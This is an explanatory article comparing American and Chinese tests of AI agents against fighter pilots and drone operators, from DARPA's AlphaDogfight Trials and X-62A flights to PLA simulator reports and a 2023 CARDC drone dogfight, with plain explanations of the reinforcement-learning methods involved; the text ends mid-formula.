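# Chinese contests between AI and fighter pilots after DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials

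## What DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials tested, and the flights that followed

Since 2020 the United States and China have both set artificial intelligence against fighter pilots, first in simulators and later in the air. The best-known contest took place in August 2020, when an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights. The Pentagon's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), staged that match as the finale of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Chinese state media reported in June 2021 that AI opponents were beating pilots of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, in simulators. In 2023 Chinese military researchers reported that an AI-flown drone had beaten a human-controlled one in real flight. The American match's organisers, winning company, runner-up and losing pilot have all described it in public.

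### Why a dogfight

A dogfight is combat between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other, in which each tries to get behind the other and into firing position. Much modern air combat is instead fought at long distance with radar and missiles. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme at DARPA, granted that dogfights were becoming less likely. Trevithick (2020) reported in *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* that Javorsek wanted them as a "gateway" to harder missions such as attacking air defences. Human pilots also learn dogfighting before they move on to harder missions.

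Dogfights also suit reinforcement learning, a way of building AI in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The agent reads the state of the fight (the positions, speeds and angles of the two aircraft) and chooses how to move the controls. The simulator then returns a new state and a number, the reward, which is higher when the agent does well. Over many repetitions, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to collect as much reward as it can over a whole fight.

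This takes far more practice than a real aircraft could provide. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), whose laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator, explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that it ran much faster than real time, so an agent could get through many fights quickly. The rules were fixed and easy to turn into a reward, and crashes did no real damage.

An untrained agent moves the controls at random and almost never points its aircraft's nose at the enemy, so it almost never earns the rewards it needs to learn. Developers address this by giving partial credit for useful steps, such as closing in from behind, or by starting with easy opponents and moving on to harder ones. The Johns Hopkins team also had its agents fight older copies of themselves, and promoted a new version once it won often enough.

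### The rules of the simulated fight

Eight teams took part, including the large defence company Lockheed Martin, a Georgia Tech research institute and Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people. At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled even to fly the aircraft. By January 2020, their flying had begun to resemble the basic manoeuvres pilots learn.

The fullest technical description of the contest comes from the runner-up. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe Lockheed Martin's agent and set out the rules under which every agent fought. There were two simulated F-16s and no missiles. There was not really a gun either. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent sat inside a cone projecting from its nose, 2 degrees wide (1 degree to each side) and reaching from 500 to 3,000 feet.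 At the far end the cone is only about 105 feet across. With the opponent inside it at a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

which gives 1 at 500 feet, half that at 1,750 feet and nothing at 3,000. An aircraft lost when its "health" ran out or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, the simulated ground. After 300 seconds the fight was a draw.

These rules rewarded steady pointing at close range. Neither side had to pull a trigger or allow for the time a shell takes to reach a moving target. The agent also received the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, so it never had to search for its opponent or guess how the other aircraft was moving. Mid-air collisions are not listed among the events that ended a fight.

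### Heron's agent and the 5–0 result

The finals ran from 18 to 20 August 2020, online because of the pandemic. Heron's agent, Falco, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4 in the last round between machines. Falco then fought a pilot identified only by his call sign, Banger. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He flew with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset. Each of the five fights began with neither aircraft in a better position.

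Falco won all five fights, mostly by shooting as the two aircraft flew at each other head-on. Banger lasted longer each time but never scored a hit. In the fifth fight he descended towards the 1,000-foot floor, hoping the agent would fly through it. This was a sensible tactic because Heron's earlier agents had done so in almost half of their defensive fights, but Heron had spent the months before the final training its agent to avoid that mistake.

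Heron's account comes largely from interviews. Its vice president, Brett Darcey, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the company began with soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm Lockheed Martin also used, and stopped making progress. Early in 2020 it switched to proximal policy optimization and restarted the training. The reward was simple, based mainly on how directly the agent pointed at its target and how far away the target was. Falco learned to shoot head-on without being told to. According to Darcey, the agents in training became so good at conventional manoeuvring that their fights kept ending in draws, and the ones that broke the deadlock were those that fired at the first pass.

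Lockheed Martin's results make that story plausible. Its agent combined three separately trained policies, with a fourth choosing among them ten times a second. One of the three was rewarded for getting behind the opponent. The other two, the "shooters", were not, and Pope and colleagues found that they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The head-on attacks that startled viewers look like a natural product of a scoring system that rewarded pointing at the opponent and did not penalize the risk of collision.

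Pope and colleagues blame their training method for the Lockheed Martin agent's losses to Falco in head-on exchanges. They had multiplied the aircraft's health by ten to make practice fights last longer, and they suspect this taught their agent to value its next position over immediate damage. In the final it landed 7 per cent more shots than Falco, but from farther away, and it tended to break off inside 800 feet while Falco kept coming. Falco often finished with little health left, which in real aircraft would mean two badly damaged jets. Banger's defeat was more lopsided. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0, a result that press accounts of the final tend to leave out, so the advantage over human pilots was not unique to Heron's agent.

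Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, attributed Falco's aim to its smooth flying. In *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the final, he explained that Falco adjusted the controls about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to do so fifty times, so Falco had to settle on a steady path. His figure also contradicts a claim in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the AI could make adjustments on a "nanosecond level", since a tenth of a second, though quicker than a person's reactions, is 100 million nanoseconds.

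Falco appears to have had between 12 and 31 years of simulated flying in about five weeks, against a league of 102 other agents. Darcey explained that the billions of dogfights reported in the press were really 4 billion time steps, which he thought lasted a tenth of a second each. The press also reported some 30 years of flying experience, which would leave about a quarter of a second for each of 4 billion fights. Darcey's step count comes to about 12.7 years, yet in the same interview he gave the total as 31 years, which would take nearly 10 billion such steps. Aviation Week quotes Heron as saying "at least" 4 billion, so the higher figure may count more of the training.

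### What the pilots objected to

Banger complained about habits he had formed in training, which Falco did not have. To prevent collisions, US Air Force training rules bar pilots from passing within 500 feet of another aircraft or firing guns from more than 135 degrees round towards the opponent's nose. Javorsek acknowledged that both aircraft routinely broke these rules in the simulator, and they would not apply in real combat. But a pilot who has followed them for 2,000 hours does not lose the habit in an afternoon, and Banger said he was uncomfortable flying "where I might run into something else".

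A US Navy F/A-18 squadron commander said in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* that Navy training also forbids head-on gunshots, and that he would consider them low-probability shots even in war. The pilot has about three seconds to judge range, lead and plane of motion while trying not to collide with the other jet. He counted 15 valid gun shots by Falco over the five fights and none by Banger. He was impressed, and fairly sure that an AI given the same data could fire a missile faster than he could.

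The most serious objection is that the AI had perfect information, which the organisers themselves list among the contest's "unrealistic characteristics". To reduce this advantage, they had Banger's headset show him range, closing speed and relative altitude, with an icon pointing to the enemy when it was out of view. But he had to read the display while flying, whereas the AI received exact numbers several times a second, and in a real fight neither side would have such exact data. The Navy commander thought that supplying an AI with data of that quality in a real aircraft would be difficult and was still some way off.

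Some of the artificial conditions favoured Banger. The fifth fight included a long turn at 9 g, nine times the force of gravity. In a real cockpit he would have had to strain every muscle to stay conscious, but in his chair he felt none of that force. The rules also barred the agents from learning during the event, while Banger could and did change his tactics between fights.

Asked about the main criticism, that the agent had a great advantage and the result was oversold, Heron's Darcey replied "absolutely it was", and added that the aim had been to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously. DARPA's claim was also narrower than many of the headlines. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek spoke of the AI beating a pilot "in this limited environment" and said the goal was to earn fighter pilots' respect. The AI seems to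 have earned Banger's respect. The pilot said afterwards that claiming not to trust its fine control and shooting would show a lack of integrity, and that in combat he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot for him.

A trained agent could outfly and outshoot an expert pilot when it had exact knowledge of both aircraft and a gun that made hits easy to score. The match could not establish how much of that advantage would remain in an aircraft with real sensors, real weapons and a pilot on board trying to survive.

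### From the simulator to the X-62A

The trials led into a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which began in 2019. Its premise is that the AI handles the manoeuvring while the pilot supervises the wider battle, and that pilots will hand over the manoeuvring only if they trust the machine. Part of the programme therefore measured pilots' trust, using jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses. DARPA had planned to test its agents on small drones before full-size aircraft. It skipped that stage, saving a year or more, because the Air Force Test Pilot School in California could offer the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft and accept commands from an AI agent.

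AI agents flew the X-62A jet on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (2023). The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot sat on board, ready to take over. The teams met no major problems but found differences from the simulator's results, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Shield AI, which had bought Heron in 2021, supplied one of the agents, but The Aviationist's *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA* (2023) noted that the laboratory's announcement did not mention Heron's AI by name.

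In September 2023 the X-62A flew under AI control against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA did not announce the test until April 2024, in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace*, which called it the first of its kind within visual range. The test school built up to it cautiously, starting the AI in defensive set-ups, then moving to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes, according to an officer of the school in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. In those passes the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. That is four times the separation that Air Force training rules require, and much farther apart than the aircraft in the simulator, which nearly collided.

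AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reported that the Air Force would not say who won the 2023 flights, so their outcome can't be compared with the 5–0 result from 2020. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) described Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall riding in the X-62A in early May 2024 while AI flew it at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet. Fortune (2024) counted about two dozen AI dogfight flights since September 2023 and reported that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots, though that claim is a reporter's summary rather than a published result.

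Such mock dogfights had become routine by September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and DARPA was turning to combat beyond visual range. In July, DARPA (2026) had announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the standard fleet, with a pilot aboard who could retake control by flipping a switch. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that the X-62A had completed 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights using data from an infrared sensor. This was a first step away from the perfect information Falco had.

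## AI opponents in Chinese simulators

Ten months after Falco beat Banger, Chinese state media reported that one of the PLA's top pilots had lost to an AI in a simulator. PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, ran the story on 12 June 2021. Global Times, a state-run paper affiliated with the Communist Party's People's Daily, published its own version the next Monday, which much of the foreign coverage relied on.

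### Fang Guoyu's win and loss

The story came from an air brigade under the Central Theatre Command, the regional command that covers Beijing. The brigade had developed the simulator with research institutes that the newspaper did not name. The brigade's commander, Du Jianfeng, said that AI-assisted training had become part of the daily routine in recent years. Fang Guoyu, the pilot in the story, led a group within the brigade and had won an air combat assessment exercise, so the AI, like Falco, faced a highly skilled pilot.

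At first Fang beat the AI without much trouble, but it gathered data from every session and became harder to beat. According to Defense Mirror's *Chinese Air Force Pilots Pit their Skills against AI Opponents*, which closely follows the Global Times version, Fang then narrowly won with a new tactic he had devised, and the AI used the same tactic to defeat him in the next session. He compared the AI to a digital "Golden Helmet" pilot, a reference to the air combat contests in which China's elite pilots compete. "The move with which you defeated it today will be in its hands tomorrow," he said, as translated in Business Insider's *China says its fighter pilots are battling AI aircraft in simulated dogfights*.

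Accounts differ on how the contest ended. Tate's article for the defence publisher Janes, *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training*, understood PLA Daily to mean that Fang eventually could not beat the AI at all. Global Times reported only that he won narrowly and then lost. Both accounts could be true if Fang kept losing, but they support quite different conclusions about how good the AI was. If the two were evenly matched and neither learned anything, Fang would still win the first fight and lose the second a quarter of the time. The only sign of learning in those two fights is the AI's reuse of Fang's tactic, and the evidence for that is the newspapers' description.

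The claim became broader as others repeated it. EurAsian Times wrote that AI opponents had outperformed many of the air force's pilots. The OECD's *Chinese AI Fighter Pilots Routinely Defeat Human Pilots in Simulated Dogfights* (2021), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary in which the Chinese systems "consistently outperform human pilots". Fang is the only pilot whose fights these accounts describe.

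### What the PLA did not disclose

The rules of the AlphaDogfight Trials are public, including the width of the gun cone, and The Decoder noted that the contest ran on JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. The PLA disclosed almost nothing comparable. It did not name the type of aircraft or describe the fights. Tate inferred from the context that they were mostly at close range, with either short-range missiles such as China's PL-10 or cannon alone. The choice of weapon would change the contest, because a pilot can fire a modern short-range missile at an opponent well to one side but has to point the aircraft itself to aim a gun. Tate also noted that the J-20 stealth fighter was the only combat aircraft in Chinese service without a cannon, so a guns-only fight would probably have involved another type.

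The reports also omitted the number of fights, the win rate, how the AI learned, and what information it received. The last two matter a great deal for judging Du's statement that the AI made "errorless tactical decisions". If Fang's opponent received exact data on both aircraft, as Falco did, some of its apparent skill came from having more information than he had.

Nobody has published a detailed description of the AI opponent that beat Fang, but Chinese researchers have described other agents in detail. *Air combat intelligent decision-making method based on self-play and deep reinforcement learning* (Shan and Zhang, 2023) lists what its agent observes, including its own position in an area 30 kilometres on each side, its altitude up to 12,000 metres and its airspeed. Shan and Zhang trained the agent for close-range combat by self-play, in which an agent practises against versions of itself.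 They also used pilots' knowledge to design its observations, possible actions and reward.

### How a pilot's tactic could come back

One way the AI could have learned Fang's tactic is from simulator recordings of his flying. Suppose the AI is close behind him. Fang cuts the throttle and pulls up hard, the AI flies past, and he drops in behind it and shoots. The manoeuvre takes 12 seconds. The simulator records the state of the fight and the positions of Fang's stick and throttle ten times a second, producing 120 pairs of a situation and an action.

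After the session, the developers relabel the recording so that Fang's aircraft counts as the agent's own and the AI's aircraft counts as the enemy. They then train the agent to imitate him. If *s* is a situation, *a* is what Fang did in it and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent would do the same, training adjusts the agent to increase

$$\sum_{t=1}^{120} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Before this training, the agent might have cut its throttle in that position 2 per cent of the time, and afterwards 60 per cent. But 120 examples are very few, and the agent would fly poorly as soon as a fight departed from the recording. So the developers also start thousands of simulated fights from points along the recording and let the agent practise by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning. In the next session, Fang gets behind the AI, which brakes and pulls up, and this time he flies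 past it.

There are simpler explanations. An engineer could have added the manoeuvre by hand to a library of set moves, and Fang would have had the same experience without the machine learning anything. The AI might also have been able to perform the move already. Ordinary practice against a copy of Fang's tactic would mainly have trained the AI to counter it. The published accounts aren't detailed enough to show which explanation is correct.

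The AI that Fang fought reportedly changed between sessions, whereas Falco stayed the same throughout its match with Banger. Fang's easy early wins were against a weaker version, and a single win rate for the whole period would have combined results against several versions.

### A training partner

The PLA presented the AI as a way to improve its pilots. Du called it a means of "sharpening the sword" because it forced pilots to invent new tactics. PLA Daily said simulators save money, make training more efficient and reduce the risks of flying. Global Times quoted an unnamed Chinese military expert who expected AI in future aircraft to work out the best tactical options and leave the pilot to choose among them.

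Whether such training helps depends on how the AI flies. Guy Snodgrass, a former instructor at TOPGUN, the US Navy's fighter weapons school, told Business Insider that an unrealistic opponent would mean "you're really just training human operators to fight AI", and at the time there were no autonomous fighters for Chinese pilots to face. A pilot who practised against Falco, for example, would spend much of his time preparing for the head-on gun attacks that US pilots are trained not to make. Snodgrass said a realistic simulator would give pilots good practice much more cheaply than real flying. He added that each session gives the AI the feedback it needs to improve, and that the Chinese could next try it in a crewed fighter.

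The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* cautioned that everything known about the system came from state-controlled media, and that it was unclear how widely the air force used it. It also described the decision by PLA Daily, a military newspaper, to show a top pilot losing as striking. That admission does little to make the story more believable, because PLA Daily's article was promoting a new training tool, and beating a prize-winning pilot makes the tool look good.

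*AI-Piloted Fighter Jets* (Schneier, 2021) quoted an assessment from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advised treating the report with caution but judged the capabilities plausible, given what Falco had done the year before. The system appeared to be for training only, and it was unclear how far it was from real-world tests. This assessment seems about right. After Heron's success, it would not be surprising if a Chinese institute had built a similar agent, but it is unclear how strong the Chinese agent was and under what conditions it won.

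The air force has since connected its simulators to real flying. Tate recalled that in November 2020 the designer of China's JL-10 training jet had expected AI to help combine real and simulated training. In August 2026, Halldale's *China Links Virtual and Real Fighter Training* described a system in which human pilots on the ground fly virtual aircraft that join real J-20, J-16 and J-10C fighters in an exercise. The article mentions AI pilots only as a future use for the flight data the system collects.

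### A drone that learned "5,000 times faster"

Three later claims came from research institutes and were supported by journal papers, which makes it easier to work out what the researchers tested. The China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC), the PLA institute in Sichuan that ran the 2023 flight test, made the first in January 2022. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese AI team claims big win in battle to teach dogfights* that CARDC's system learned 5,000 times faster than its American counterpart.

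The institute's paper is Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Intelligent air combat decision making and simulation based on deep reinforcement learning*. Its references include DARPA's notice of the AlphaDogfight final and the original paper on proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that Heron used. The researchers simulated combat between a drone and a jet fighter, and Chen reported that the drone won most of its encounters after 800,000 simulations. Heron's agent had taken "more than 4 billion rounds". Dividing one number by the other gives the headline figure:

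$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000{,}000}{800{,}000} = 5{,}000$$

The 5,000-fold advantage may compare different units. Heron's 4 billion were time steps of perhaps a tenth of a second each, while CARDC's 800,000 simulations may have been whole fights. If each fight lasted one minute, the simulations would total 480 million steps at ten steps a second, and the advantage would fall to about eightfold. If each lasted five minutes, the limit in the AlphaDogfight rules, it would be less than twofold. The 5,000-fold figure holds only if a "simulation" was a single time step, in which case the drone learned to win from about 22 hours of simulated flying.

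Even a correct count would not show which method was better, because an agent needs less practice to beat a weak opponent than a strong one. CARDC's drone won "most" of its encounters with a simulated jet. Chen mentions no human pilot in the test, though the researchers thought faster learning could help a drone recognise "cheating manoeuvres" by human pilots.

### An agent that explains its decisions

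In 2024 a team at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an worked on getting air combat AI to explain its actions. Researchers call a trained agent a black box because it is a large set of numbers, and a pilot flying alongside it cannot tell why it makes a particular turn. Chen wrote in *Breaking the black box* that China had overcome a hurdle that had "baffled militaries for years". Inquirer's *Chinese air combat AI can explain its actions* credited the system to Zhang Dong, an associate professor at the university.

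The team's journal paper is more modest. In *Decision-making method for air combat maneuver based on explainable reinforcement learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate how important each of the drone's decisions is, and estimate the intention behind its manoeuvres with a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates the probabilities of several possible intentions as new evidence arrives. As an invented example, suppose that attack and escape start out equally likely, and that a turn towards the enemy is four times as likely in an attack as in an escape. One such turn raises the probability of attack from 50 to 80 per cent, and a second raises it to 94. The researchers use the importance calculations and intention estimates to revise the agent's reward and training.

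So the explanation is partly one model's estimate of what another is doing. It could help a pilot anticipate a drone's next move and help developers find faults in training. But it could also be wrong, and a pilot who trusted an incorrect label such as "attacking" would be worse off than one who had no label.

iHLS's *No More Blackbox* reported that the new agent achieved an "almost perfect win rate" after 20,000 rounds of training, while a conventional agent reached only 90 per cent after 50,000. That conventional agent needed one-sixteenth of the 800,000 simulations reported for CARDC's drone in 2022, which shows how little these counts mean across different simulators and opponents. Yang and colleagues tested their method by simulation and comparative analysis, and their summary of the work mentions no human opponent. According to iHLS, the system was still limited to ground simulators.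 Its win rate is evidence that the revised training worked better in that simulator. Whether pilots understood the explanations, or trusted the agent more because of them, would take an experiment with pilots.

### Predicting a jet's path from its rudder

The Star's *China’s red-eye AI just killed human pilots’ last hope to win*, a South China Morning Post story from March 2025, has the boldest headline of the three, but the test it describes was not a dogfight. Lin Zhiwei and colleagues at an institute of Norinco, China's largest arms supplier, had published the work in the *Journal of Gun Launch & Control* in December 2024. They aimed to improve fire control, the calculation of where to point a weapon so that it hits a moving target.

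Most prediction methods extend the path an aircraft has already flown, so they lag when a pilot turns suddenly. Lin's team tried to predict turns sooner by watching the movable surfaces on the wings and tail, which shift before the aircraft changes course. A modified version of YOLOv8, an image-recognition network, finds these surfaces in infrared images and measures their movement. A long short-term memory network, a type designed for sequences, then uses the measurements to predict where the aircraft will go.

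The researchers tested this on simulated flights of an American F-15. In one, the jet released its weapons at low altitude and then climbed steeply. In another, it dived and swerved to avoid fire. The reported targeting error was under two metres, a tenth of the error from traditional methods.

It is hard to see how this would work at the distances mentioned. The researchers cite an existing Chinese infrared sensor with a resolution of 0.375 milliradians at 8 kilometres. At that range, the smallest detail it can separate is

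$$8{,}000 \text{ m} \times 0.000375 = 3 \text{ m}$$

across. The same story gives the F-15's rudder as 1.5 metres and its elevator as 2 metres, and has the system detecting changes of millimetres. Software can sometimes pick up shifts smaller than one point of an image, but a sensor that sees an entire rudder as less than a single point is a poor instrument for measuring its angle. The method looks more plausible at a few hundred metres.

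According to the story, the AI also anticipates each change of course within milliseconds, "leaving no window for evasion". Lin's method could make the first shot more accurate, but a pilot could still evade it because the shell takes time to arrive and no camera can detect a rudder movement he has not yet made. If the shell takes two seconds, a pilot who begins a 5 g turn just after the shot will be nearly 100 metres from where he would otherwise have been.

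The researchers stressed that the system was for aiming weapons rather than for fully autonomous attacks. The test was still reported as another AI victory over pilots. In April 2025 The Runway, an Australian air force website, listed an article by Mishra (2025) titled *Chinese pilots defeated by AI in high-intensity, unpredictable air combat simulations*. The aircraft in the test was a simulated American one, and The Star's account of the simulations mentions no pilot at its controls.

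## The 2023 drone dogfight and later AI-flown aircraft

After its 2022 simulations, CARDC tested an AI agent in real flight. The main account in English is the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*, which describes a fight between two small fixed-wing drones. An onboard computer flew one, and a person on the ground flew the other by remote control.

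CARDC's team studied dogfights because it expected stealth and electronic jamming to push 25 to 40 per cent of future air combat back to close range. DARPA's reason was less direct, as it valued dogfights as a step towards harder missions.

### Ninety seconds

The human operator moved first and tried to gain an advantage. The AI countered and settled in close behind him. He then dived, much as Banger had done in his fifth fight against Falco, hoping the AI would follow and hit the ground. The AI moved into an attacking position and waited for him to pull up, which he would eventually have to do.

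The operator also tried rolling scissors, in which two aircraft spiral around each other and each tries to move forward more slowly so that the other ends up in front. This failed too, and the researchers stopped the fight after about 90 seconds because he could not shake off the AI.

Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight* described this as a defeat "in a swift 90 seconds", but 90 seconds is when the researchers concluded that the human would not win. The South China Morning Post mentions no simulated gun, hits or score, and the AI won on position. Position is a sensible way to judge a practice fight, but winning that way is a weaker result than Falco's, because an aircraft can stay behind its opponent for a long time without pointing its nose accurately enough to shoot.

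### Which paper, and what kind of fight

The newspaper named the project's leader as Huang Juntao and the journal as *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*. The paper is almost certainly *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). The journal received it on 8 October 2022, which fits the newspaper's October submission date, and published it on 24 February 2023, three days before the date the newspaper gives. Its corresponding author is Huang Jiangtao, so "Juntao" looks like a misspelling. Five of its eight authors also worked on the 2022 simulation paper by Zhou and colleagues.

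The newspaper calls the fight "real-life" but also says that the team called off "the simulation". Both drones were probably in the air, with only the combat simulated. The account mentions a test flight and a computer installed in the plane, and it contrasts the event with the X-62A's flights of December 2022, whose opponents existed only in software. Journalists also use "simulation" for practice fights between real aircraft. GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* (2024) called the X-62A's September 2023 encounter an "in-air dogfight simulation", although both jets were flying. A minimum altitude may also have stood in for the ground, since a real crash would have destroyed a drone.

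If so, CARDC flew an AI against a human-controlled aircraft at least 11 months before the X-62A met a crewed F-16. DARPA could still claim the first such test with a full-size fighter.

The newspaper describes one fight and gives no total. A single win is compatible with almost any level of skill. If *p* is the AI's chance of winning each fight, its chance of winning *n* in a row is *p* to the power *n*. Suppose we rule out any *p* that would produce the observed run of wins less than 5 per cent of the time. The lowest value that survives is

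$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For one win, this lower bound is 0.05, so an AI that normally loses 19 fights out of 20 could not be ruled out. For five wins, as Falco had against Banger, it is 0.55, so the AI would have to be at least slightly better than its opponent. CARDC's evidence is stronger than this calculation suggests, because the operator tried several different escapes, all of which failed. However, the researchers may have flown other fights that went less well.

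Some later reports described several human opponents, but the original story has one operator on the ground. Futurism wrote that the AI had "bested humans", and TweakTown's *AI-powered fighter pilot beats humans in real dogfight for the first time* had it competing against "human fighter pilots". ForkLog's *AI pilot beats human in aerial dogfight in 90 seconds* calls the operator an experienced pilot, which could mean experience with drones or with jets. The South China Morning Post similarly wrote that Heron's AI had defeated "some of the most experienced F-16 pilots" in the American contest, where it had beaten only one, Banger.

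### The computer and the training

The AI ran on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small, low-power computer made for robots and drones. According to the South China Morning Post, US export restrictions on Nvidia's most powerful chips did not cover the Jetson series.

The TX2 is well able to make the reported 1,000 decisions a second. For example, an agent might read 20 numbers describing the fight, pass them through two layers of 256 artificial neurons and produce four commands. Each decision would take about 72,000 multiplications, so 1,000 decisions would take 72 million, and the TX2 can do hundreds of billions of calculations a second. Training takes much more computation, but the developers do it beforehand on larger machines.

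Deciding 1,000 times a second might not help either. Falco beat Banger with about ten adjustments a second. If the opponent's position arrived ten times a second, 99 of every 100 decisions would rely on a position the agent had already used.

The CARDC paper cites an algorithm called TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). It is plausible that the researchers used TD3, although the citation alone doesn't prove it. Three of them, Huang, Zhou and Zhang, later worked on a version of it with Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Close-range Air Combat Autonomous Maneuver Decision-Making of UAV Based on TD3-Transformer*. TD3 also suits flying because it can output any value in a range, such as how hard to turn, instead of choosing from a fixed list.

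TD3 trains two kinds of neural network together. The actor chooses an action based on the current situation, and the critic estimates how much reward that action will eventually bring. Training gradually shifts the actor towards the actions the critic rates highly, including those it overrates by mistake. If a hard left turn is really worth 10 points but the critic estimates 13, the actor will learn to turn left too often. The critic also learns partly from its own estimates of future reward, so the error spreads to earlier moments in the fight.

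TD3 therefore uses two critics and believes the less optimistic one. After each step, it trains both towards the value

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s', a'),\; Q_2(s', a')\big)$$

Here *r* is the reward the agent has received, *s′* is the new situation and *a′* is the action the actor would take in it. *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the critics' estimates, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the critics' estimates are 13 and 9. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 9, or about 9.9. Using the first critic's estimate instead would give about 13.9.

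TD3 also adds a little random noise to *a′*, so that an action cannot score well merely because the critics overrate one exact stick position. It updates the actor less often than the critics, usually half as often, to give the critics' estimates time to settle. The CARDC paper also cites prioritized experience replay, in which the agent replays past moments, most often those where its predictions were least accurate.

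### The person on the ground

A pilot in a cockpit can look over a shoulder to follow an attacker, feel how hard the aircraft is turning, and tell from the shaking of the airframe how close it is to a stall. An operator on the ground can do none of this. If he flew by a forward-facing camera, he could not see the AI while it was behind him, where it spent much of the fight. If he watched from the ground, he had to work out which way two tiny aircraft were pointing. From 500 metres away, a drone with a two-metre wingspan looks less than half as wide as the full moon.

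Radio and video links also add delay. If the delay totalled a fifth of a second, a drone flying at 30 metres a second would travel six metres before the operator's response to a picture took effect, not counting his reaction time. The AI was on board, so it controlled its own aircraft without that delay.

The AI may also have had more information about its opponent. The South China Morning Post reported that it used data from sensors "on board the aircraft or from the ground". An easy way to run such a test is to have each drone radio its position to a ground station, which relays it to the other drone. If CARDC did this, the AI never had to find its opponent, and the test shared the main weakness of the AlphaDogfight Trials.

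Huang's team pointed out that a sharp turn can injure a human pilot or drain blood from the pilot's brain, while a machine faces neither risk. But the operator, like Banger in his simulator, felt none of the force of a hard turn, so this test doesn't show how much that advantage matters.

### From a simulator to a drone, and from a drone to a fighter

An agent that flies well in a simulator may fly badly in a real aircraft because it has learned the simulator's inaccuracies. Suppose the simulated drone stops rolling the instant the agent centres the controls, while the real one takes a tenth of a second to respond. To roll to 90 degrees at 180 degrees a second, the agent centres the controls exactly at 90, but the real drone carries on to 108. The agent corrects, overshoots the other way and may end up rocking from side to side while its opponent escapes. Wind and sensor errors add to the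 problem. Developers can randomly vary the delay, the wind and the aircraft's weight during training, so that the agent has to learn to fly in a way that works across all these conditions.

Huang's team said that a small aircraft can carry only limited computing power, that the open air is less predictable than a mathematical model, and that a crash is costly and dangerous. They said hardly anyone had reported taking this technology from theory into practice. They claimed that the test had "proved the engineering feasibility" of an AI pilot, but their agent still had to train in simulation on a large computer on the ground. They hoped the next version could learn during a flight.

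They also said that the AI's decision-making was independent of any particular aircraft's hardware, which the newspaper took to mean that it could fly almost any fighter the PLA has. This suggests that the agent chooses a manoeuvre and an ordinary autopilot works out how to move the control surfaces. A later paper makes that reading more likely. In *Intelligent flight control test of unmanned aerial vehicle*, Quan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), again including Huang, had a neural network fly a scaled-down model aircraft by operating the controls directly. The network controlled only the thrust and the elevator, which raises and lowers the nose, so it could make the aircraft climb, descend and change speed but did not control turning. Quan and colleagues called the results a preliminary verification and named distrust of "black box" networks as the main obstacle to practical use. If direct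 control of two commands was still worth a flight test in 2026, the dogfighting agent of 2022 probably left the basic flying to a more conventional system.

Such a division would make the software easier to install in another aircraft. It would not make its tactics right for that aircraft. In a level turn, the rate at which an aircraft changes direction is

$$\omega = \frac{g\sqrt{n^2 - 1}}{v}$$

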